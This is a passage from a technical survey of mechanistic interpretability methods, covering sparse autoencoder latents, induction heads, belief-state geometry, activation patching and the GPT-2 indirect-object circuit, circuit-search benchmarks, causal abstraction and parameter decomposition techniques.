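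A person cannot read tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to label them. Given passages in which a latent is active, the model generates a short description, such as "legal terms". A second model uses that description to predict where the latent will be active in new passages, and researchers score the label by how often the predictions are correct. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.90 on labelling, but SAEs whose directions were kept close to random ones scored almost as well.

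The sparsity assumption can also mislead researchers about which latents are real. Many SAEs have some "dense" latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These are hard to label, and researchers have suspected that they are by-products of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's hidden states and training a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents, but dense latents did appear when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's hidden states.

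Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Latents cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues could also explain what many of the dense latents do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. This information is useful almost everywhere, so there is no reason to expect these latents to be sparse. Others raise the scores of all tokens that begin with a particular letter. Ablating one dense latent noticeably changed how spread out the model's predictions were, so at least some of them affect the output.

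A few dense latents seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of latents in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from press conferences. When the researchers steered the model along such pairs, its text often moved towards the topic the latent had tracked in the same passage. A language model given examples from other passages usually could not tell which latent the results matched. An automatic label based on one set of passages could therefore be accurate for those passages and wrong for others.

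### Scoring attention heads

Researchers with a specific behaviour in mind can also look for structure in attention patterns. An induction head, for example, helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, the head attends from the second "Barack" to "Obama" and raises the score of "Obama" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues described such heads in 2021 in small transformers with two attention layers. The first layer records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head in the second layer attends to a position where that previous token matches the current one.

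To find induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, ordinary word associations don't help predict the second copy. The token at position n + k is the same as the one at position k, so an induction head should attend to position k + 1. A head's score is the average attention weight A_(n+k),(k+1) over the second copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. If n is 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores less than 0.02.

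In 2022, Olsson and colleagues compared this score with the model's loss. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. This difference becomes more negative as the model makes better use of earlier tokens. During training, it changed abruptly in the same short period that induction heads formed. Models with one layer, which cannot form induction heads in this way, showed no such change.

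The timing suggests that induction heads cause much of the improvement, but other parts of the network might have formed in the same period. The attention score measures only where a head attends, so a head with a high score could write something unrelated into the residual stream.

### Belief states: a shape predicted in advance

With most of these methods, researchers find a pattern first and interpret it afterwards. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead calculated what shape the hidden states should form, then checked whether they formed it.

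Their training data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few hidden states and emits a token each time it moves from one to the next. The network receives only the tokens. To predict them as well as possible, an ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state, called a belief state, and update it after every token. If the current belief is the row vector η, the belief after token x is

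η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

T^(x) contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add to one.

One simple source emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. Call its three states S0, S1 and SR, after what comes next. An observer who does not know where the cycle starts would update as follows:

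| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that. This second token is certain to be 0 after the sequence 0, 1, but has a three in four chance of being 1 after the sequence 1, 0. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this difference.

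An ideal belief about which of three states a source is in consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For a three-state source called Mess3, the points for all possible token sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional residual stream to these beliefs. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal.

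A regression on 64 dimensions might produce a given shape by chance, so they ran several controls. The fractal was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put all the points near the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, however, the next-token predictions alone have nearly the same geometry as the beliefs. The two are easier to tell apart in a second source, RRXOR, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. RRXOR emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers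 had to join the hidden states of all the layers to recover the whole shape, because no single layer contained it.

A network trained to predict one token at a time can benefit from encoding information that the next prediction doesn't need, because later positions read from earlier ones. Othello models provide some evidence for this. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, in which training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model. But that model also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, which could account for some of the difference.

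In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how the network builds the fractal. Ideal belief updating handles one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In their one-layer networks, attention added a separate correction for each earlier token, and the corrections shrank with distance. This produced a different fractal, which the MLP layer then turned into the correct one. An equation for updating under this constraint closely matched the intermediate fractal, though here the researchers had seen the shape before they explained it.

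The theory also makes predictions about sources with several independent parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five sources with three-dimensional hidden states into a single stream of tokens. Representing every combination jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing each source separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about ten dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the network's hidden states. Results were similar in larger networks, which had enough dimensions for the joint representation.

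All these sources are far simpler than language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tried to use a more realistic source. Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text while its hidden states were pushed along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active one changed to one of its two neighbours. A smaller model trained on this text had hidden states that predicted the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. In a control, the active direction could change to any of the other seven. The model trained on the control text still reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the current direction and did not depend on the ring.

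Jerpelea also averaged the hidden states for each of the eight directions, and the averages formed a neat ring. Much of this was an artefact, because the hidden state just after a switch still contains traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls neighbours together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main dimensions, but a more targeted search still found a ring that accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. The true order of the directions fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it did not fit unusually well in either control model.

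Nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for a model trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE latents whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape. If the shape represents beliefs, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single latent does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test. The most promising one seemed to separate first, second and third person, but it passed only near the corners of its triangle, not in the middle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

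### What observation can establish

Observation can show that a hidden state contains certain information in an easily readable form. With a good baseline, it can also show that the network computed that information rather than just passing on what was obvious from the input. It can also provide strong evidence for or against a theory that predicts a specific shape, as it did for the theory that predicted the Mess3 fractal.

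A probe cannot show that a network uses the information in its hidden states. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, studied Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as response times. A probe on Toto's hidden states estimated how bursty a series would soon become. When the researchers blended hidden states from bursty series into those of quiet ones, the probe's estimate usually rose more than it did with hidden states from randomly chosen series, but the forecasts did not become consistently burstier.

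Accurate probes do not show that a network applies its rule consistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a result by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games. The model predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues argue that a model can predict legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly on familiar games while relying on memorised patterns.

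Hidden states may still give some warning of such failures. In the model trained on random games, Cao and colleagues measured how far the hidden state shifted from one turn to the next, and found that the shifts tended to be smaller after an illegal move than before it. A score based on these shifts distinguished illegal from legal moves with an AUC-ROC of about 0.68, which rose to 0.75 when they measured the shifts in the latents of one type of SAE. The scores for legal and illegal moves overlapped considerably.

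A linear search can fail for reasons other than superposition. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that solves RRXOR perfectly, although its belief states are not linearly readable.

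## Finding the parts that do the work by intervening on them

Because a probe can read information that a model never uses, researchers find the parts a model uses by changing what one part computes and measuring how much the output changes. They need a task-specific metric, which expresses the behaviour as a number, and usually a second prompt to supply the changed values.

The most studied example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

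### Patching one activation at a time

Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour with the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The probability of the right name averaged only 49% because other words can also follow "gave a drink to", but the logit difference compares only the two names.

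The researcher also needs a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original (clean) prompt but lacks the information that determines its answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", for example, makes "John" the right answer. In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, replace one activation with its saved value and let the later layers recompute. The metric shows how much of the original behaviour this restores:

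share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. If patching one head raises the difference from −3.5 to −1.4, that head restores 2.1 of the 7 points, or 30%. A head that leaves the difference at −3.5 when patched restores 0%.

A head that computes the same thing for the original and corrupted prompts always scores zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. The corrupted prompt therefore helps define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that replacing a name with a random one changes the question to how the model chooses the right name over a random one.

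### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, copying activations from corrupted prompts into clean runs. Their corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They also used a narrower technique, path patching, which changes a head's output only in the input to chosen later parts of the model. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

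The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. Induction heads send a similar signal by another route, with the help of heads that record the previous token.
2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John". Their output makes the next group attend less to "John".
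3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the last step comes from both hidden states and parameters. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the hidden state at a name and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

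Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

### Heads that depend on one another

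Backup heads are a problem for any method that tests one part at a time. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer, and the logit difference is 4 when the model has the answer and 0 when it does not. The table compares this case with one where the model needs both heads.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads have clean values | 4 | 4 |
| One head has its clean value | 4 | 0 |
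| Neither head has its clean value | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from corrupting one head in a clean run | 0 | 4 |
| Gain from restoring one head in a corrupted run | 4 | 0 |

Two redundant heads both appear useless when corrupted one at a time, as do two necessary heads when restored one at a time. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the loss from corrupting a head equals the gain from restoring it plus an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. Here the interaction is −4 for the redundant heads and +4 for the necessary ones.

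The same problem appears in GPT-2 small. Corrupting single heads makes the backup name movers look unimportant. Restoring single heads gives the duplicate token and previous token heads scores near zero, because these heads matter only when other heads are also working. Corrupting and restoring ranked the heads similarly when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. The effects of heads also do not add up, since ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference more than ablating all 144 heads did.

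One remedy is to stop other heads from compensating. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) hold some of the later heads at their clean values while they patch earlier ones. This step raised the effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of the backups from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers ranked first.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation copies it from another prompt, as activation patching does.

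Suppose a head outputs 5 when a name appears twice and 3 when none does. Zero ablation changes the 5 to 0, which removes the signal about repetition but also a constant 3 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation over indirect object prompts leaves the output at 5, because all of these prompts repeat a name, so the head looks unimportant. Mean ablation over prompts with three different names changes the output to 3, which removes only the signal. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over three-name prompts after zero ablation gave noisy results. Resampling has the advantage that the model actually produces the new value for some input, but the value may carry details of that prompt.

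Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the choice matters. For each published circuit, they made variants of equal size by swapping some of its components. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the one with output probabilities closer to the full model's also answered new prompts better. The table shows how often the closer variant did worse. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start.

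| Replacement value | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Mean | 24.7% | 6.2% |
| Zero | 19.5% | 53.4% |

The comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to test the answers. But it still shows that changing only the replacement value can change how the same circuits rank. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the unusual inputs that the remaining parts receive when everything else is replaced. Restoring selected signals from the intact model corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases where the error had persisted.

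### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) the average when they ablate everything outside the circuit C. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit without a set of heads K.

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so that the circuit performs the task about as well as the model does.
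- **Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond in the same way to further damage.
- **Minimality** requires that, for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each head should matter in at least one situation.

Checking for completeness can reveal that a circuit is missing backup components. In the example with two redundant heads, a circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that head from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 4.

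The published circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%. The completeness gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but it did much worse on the easier completeness tests.

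Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that make the model fail. The model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated and choosing the other, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct answer, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They note that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that their analysis does not fully explain what the heads do on these prompts.

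### Automated search

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand. Automated methods treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and look for a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on each edge in turn. If the output hardly changes, it removes that edge permanently.

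Testing every edge exactly takes one run of the model per edge, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass, the calculation that gives gradients in training. If m is the metric and h an activation, the estimate is

effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂m/∂h

The gradient ∂m/∂h measures how m responds to a tiny change in h, but patching usually makes a large one. Suppose m = ReLU(h), with h = 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The true effect is 2 − 0 = 2. The gradient at the clean value is 1, so multiplying the change in h by the gradient gives an estimate of 4 × 1 = 4. The gradient at the corrupted value is 0, which gives an estimate of 0.

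Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points (−1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2), the average gradient is 0.6 and the estimate is 2.4. This is closer to the effect of patching one part alone, which doesn't capture interactions between parts.

Mask methods such as edge pruning evaluate many edges together. They give each edge a number α between 0 and 1 and replace its signal with α times the normal value plus (1 − α) times the corrupted value. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping as few edges as possible.

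Attribution methods need a matched clean and corrupted prompt for every example. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for this work, says that circuit discovery has largely stayed with a few standard tasks mainly because such pairs are hard to write.

### How the search methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares search methods on indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It defines faithfulness as a ratio:

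f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. When f = 1, the circuit matches the full model. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and Mueller and colleagues plot f against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, ∫ f dk, where k is the share of edges kept. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. A circuit with f = 2 therefore raises CPR, where higher is better, but worsens CMD, where 0 is best.

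These are the CMD scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
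| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both measures. Exact patching, which tests each edge separately, did poorly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Mean ablation probably did worse partly because the benchmark evaluates circuits with resampled activations.

A shared task later in 2025 brought moderate improvements (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than integrated gradients on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 (a CMD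 of 0.45, compared with 0.14).

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced the mask method that produced the largest improvement. The method keeps a randomly chosen number of components at each training step, so it learns a single ranking that works for circuits of every size. Its average CPR on the benchmark's leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method.

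A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the released Matryoshka circuits made of whole heads and layers by adding up 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, where a perfect total is 12. The Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0, and the paper's own method scored 9.1. The Matryoshka ranking is good at finding parts that promote the right answer, but its circuits do not closely reproduce how strongly the whole network prefers that answer.

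Their own method learns which sets of heads have a large effect when patched together. They also score circuits by how much performance drops when they remove the circuit, then subtract the average damage to other tasks. The subtraction matters because, on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads found by integrated gradients disrupted the intended task about as much as removing those found by the best methods, but for three of five tasks it damaged other tasks more. Averaged over three models, the new method with its default settings scored hardly better than exact patching of single heads, at 0.65 against 0.64 before subtracting the damage and 0.48 against 0.47 after. On Llama-3.1 8B, however, it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching.

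Better search cannot correct for a score that ranks the wrong circuit higher. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automated methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the score ranked the circuit that did worse on new prompts above the other, even with resampling.

### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about what they compute. The researcher writes a high-level model, a small program whose variables represent steps the network might take, and matches each variable to part of the network's hidden state. For two-digit addition, one variable could represent the carried digit.

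An interchange intervention tests a proposed match between a variable in a program and part of a network's hidden state. It replaces the variable's value on one input (the base) with its value on another (the source). Mueller and colleagues give the example of 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, with the carry as the variable. In the program, 7 + 5 carries a one and 0 + 7 does not, so adding 17 and 25 with the source's carry gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then copies the matching part of the hidden state from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the network also outputs 32, the result supports the match.

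The variable may lie along directions that do not line up with any single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these directions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), who use it to forecast a model's errors in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write its intervention as

r = (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_source

Here r_base and r_source are the hidden states at the same place in the two runs. The rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. QᵀQ keeps the part of a hidden state that lies along these directions, and I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. For example, if Q is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), then r_base = (3, 1) has the value 2.6 along it and r_source = (1, 5) has 4.6. The intervention moves r_base by 2 along this direction, to (4.2, 2.6), so its value along Q now matches the source's 4.6. Its value along the perpendicular direction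 (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.8.

Training leaves the network's parameters fixed and adjusts only Q. It minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the program's answer after the intervention. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on N pairs of inputs:

IIA = (1/N) Σ_i 1[network's answer after the swap = program's answer after the swap]

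The bracket is 1 if the two answers for pair i agree and 0 otherwise. Some pairs are easy because both sums carry a one, so swapping the carry changes nothing. An IIA score therefore means little without a baseline.

The benchmark's second track uses IIA to compare methods for finding variables. The table gives IIA as a percentage for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer. The variables are the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, the country a city is in, and the carried one in an addition problem. Swapping the country must also leave the city's continent and language unchanged.

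| Method | Option position | Country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 64 | 65 |
| Selected entries of the hidden state | 73 | 59 | 58 |
| Selected SAE latents | 65 | 57 | 55 |
| Whole hidden state | 68 | 53 | 45 |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the program's answers, while the two "selected" methods use those answers only to choose among existing features. It is fairer to compare the two selected methods with each other, and there SAE latents did no better than the ordinary entries of the hidden state.

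Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama-3.1 and results no better than chance in Gemma-2 2B. These models may add without one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do with its two parallel paths, or they may represent the carry in a way that linear methods cannot find.

In the 2025 shared task, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. The best IIA for the country in Llama-3.1 rose from 64% to 79%, but the best IIA for the carry stayed at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may find almost any variable, including one the network does not contain, and call for further checks. Even linear methods can give misleading results when they patch only some directions of a hidden state.

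## Decomposing the parameters themselves

Most of the methods described so far analyse hidden states instead of parameters. They can find a direction that represents a news organisation, for example, without identifying which parameters produce it or which ones use it later. Some researchers therefore try to split the parameters themselves into parts that each do one job.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may together store this fact. But if we write all the network's parameters as one long vector, part of that vector should implement it. Removing that part should change the output when the network uses the fact, and only then. The paper calls such a part a mechanism.

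They also wanted to avoid feature splitting, in which an SAE with more latents often replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones. The features researchers find therefore depend on the size of SAE they choose. Transcoders, which use similar latents to predict a layer's output from its input, have the same problem. Even if a layer only multiplies its input by one matrix, a transcoder can describe it with a growing number of narrow latents. Decomposing the parameters limits this kind of splitting because the parts have to add up to the original parameters.

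### Where singular value decomposition falls short

The standard way to split a matrix into simple parts is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = Σ_c σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c, scaled by σ_c. In SVD, the reading directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. SVD therefore can't produce more parts than the original matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer.

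This is too few when features are in superposition. Take the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The matrix W that stores them has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). SVD can return only two parts. These can, for example, be one that computes x_1 − 0.5x_2 − 0.5x_3 and one that computes 0.87x_2 − 0.87x_3, and neither matches a feature. If we instead put each column in its own matrix and fill the rest with zeros, we get three rank-one matrices that also add up to W. When only the first feature is active, we can delete the other two matrices without changing the output.

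SVD also decomposes each matrix separately, so the result does not depend on what later layers do with the matrix's output. If a mechanism uses neurons in two layers, SVD does not show that those neurons are part of the same mechanism.

### The attribution-based method

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It looks for components P_1, P_2, …, each as large as the whole network, that meet three demands:

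- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original parameters θ. Training minimises the mean squared difference between θ and Σ_c P_c. This is a demand on the parameters, whereas a circuit's faithfulness concerns its behaviour.
- **Minimality.** The network needs as few components as possible on any one input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up only the k components with the largest estimates and trains this sum to give the same output as the original network.
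- **Simplicity.** Each component uses as little machinery as possible. The method penalises Σ|σ|^p, where the σ are the singular values of a component's matrices and p is between 0 and 1. This favours components that read and write along few directions.

The researchers tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored five features in two dimensions. APD found five components whose directions almost exactly matched the columns of the network's weight matrix (an average cosine similarity of 0.998), though they were about 11% too short. Another network computed x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs using 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. It also found one for each function when the neurons were divided between two layers, but more of the components mixed two functions.

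APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. The gradient estimates can also be badly wrong for large changes, as in attribution patching.

### The stochastic method

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems with a method, SPD, that splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ. Unlike in SVD, the directions need not be perpendicular, so there can be more subcomponents than rows or columns. Researchers can later group subcomponents that the network uses together, including those in different layers, into full components.

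SPD replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed k with a learned causal importance, g_c(x), which is a number between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on an input x.
2. Use small additional networks to predict g_c(x) for every subcomponent.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and compute a mask, m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
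4. Rebuild each matrix as W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ and run the network again.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictors so that the two outputs match, the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and the penalty Σ_c |g_c|^p is small.

If g_c is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent stays in full. If g_c is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the output must not depend on how much of the subcomponent remains. The penalty pushes every importance towards zero, while matching the original output keeps importance high for the subcomponents needed for that input.

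On the network with five features, SPD recovered the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 1%. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the network. Although SPD had many spare subcomponents, it used only five for the features and two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to that matrix. APD failed on this network.

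For the network with 100 functions, APD had split the MLP's output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that the network used together, so they formed a single component. The researchers believe that APD's result was wrong because of a badly chosen k. A decomposition can therefore look sensible, with one part for each known function, and still be wrong.

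In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers by letting the importance predictors take other tokens into account. They first decomposed a two-layer model that had learned to find an earlier copy of a marker token and output the token after it. SPD recovered the two expected steps of an induction head. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each, while the second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it has to transmit which of 128 tokens to output.

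Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first MLP layer, they found subcomponents that were active only on parts of one athlete's name. Suppressing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf. With so little data, most subcomponents are unused, and training can make them perform computations that the original model never did. Christensen and Smith added a loss to discourage these new computations.

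### Why adversarial ablations are harder to pass

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD keeps SPD's random masks and adds masks that an optimiser adjusts, within the same limits of g_c to 1, to push the network's output as far as possible from the original. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances to reduce that difference.

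The aim is to be able to remove any combination of unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Deleting all of them at once is a much weaker test, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe a useless decomposition that would pass it. The decomposition has a made-up subcomponent for each training input, which produces the right output by itself and is marked as important on that input only. This lookup table fails when some of the other subcomponents remain switched on, because they interfere with the output.

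Random masks would expose the lookup table, but they can miss rarer failures. Suppose that 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Keeping them all or deleting them all leaves the logit unchanged. With random masks, most of the changes still cancel, and the logit typically shifts by about 0.9. An adversarially chosen mask can shift it by 50 by keeping the 500 that raise the logit and deleting the other 500.

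Explanations that pass the harder test should also be possible to combine. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should explain the output on both. Without robustness, the subcomponents added for one input could disrupt the output on the other.

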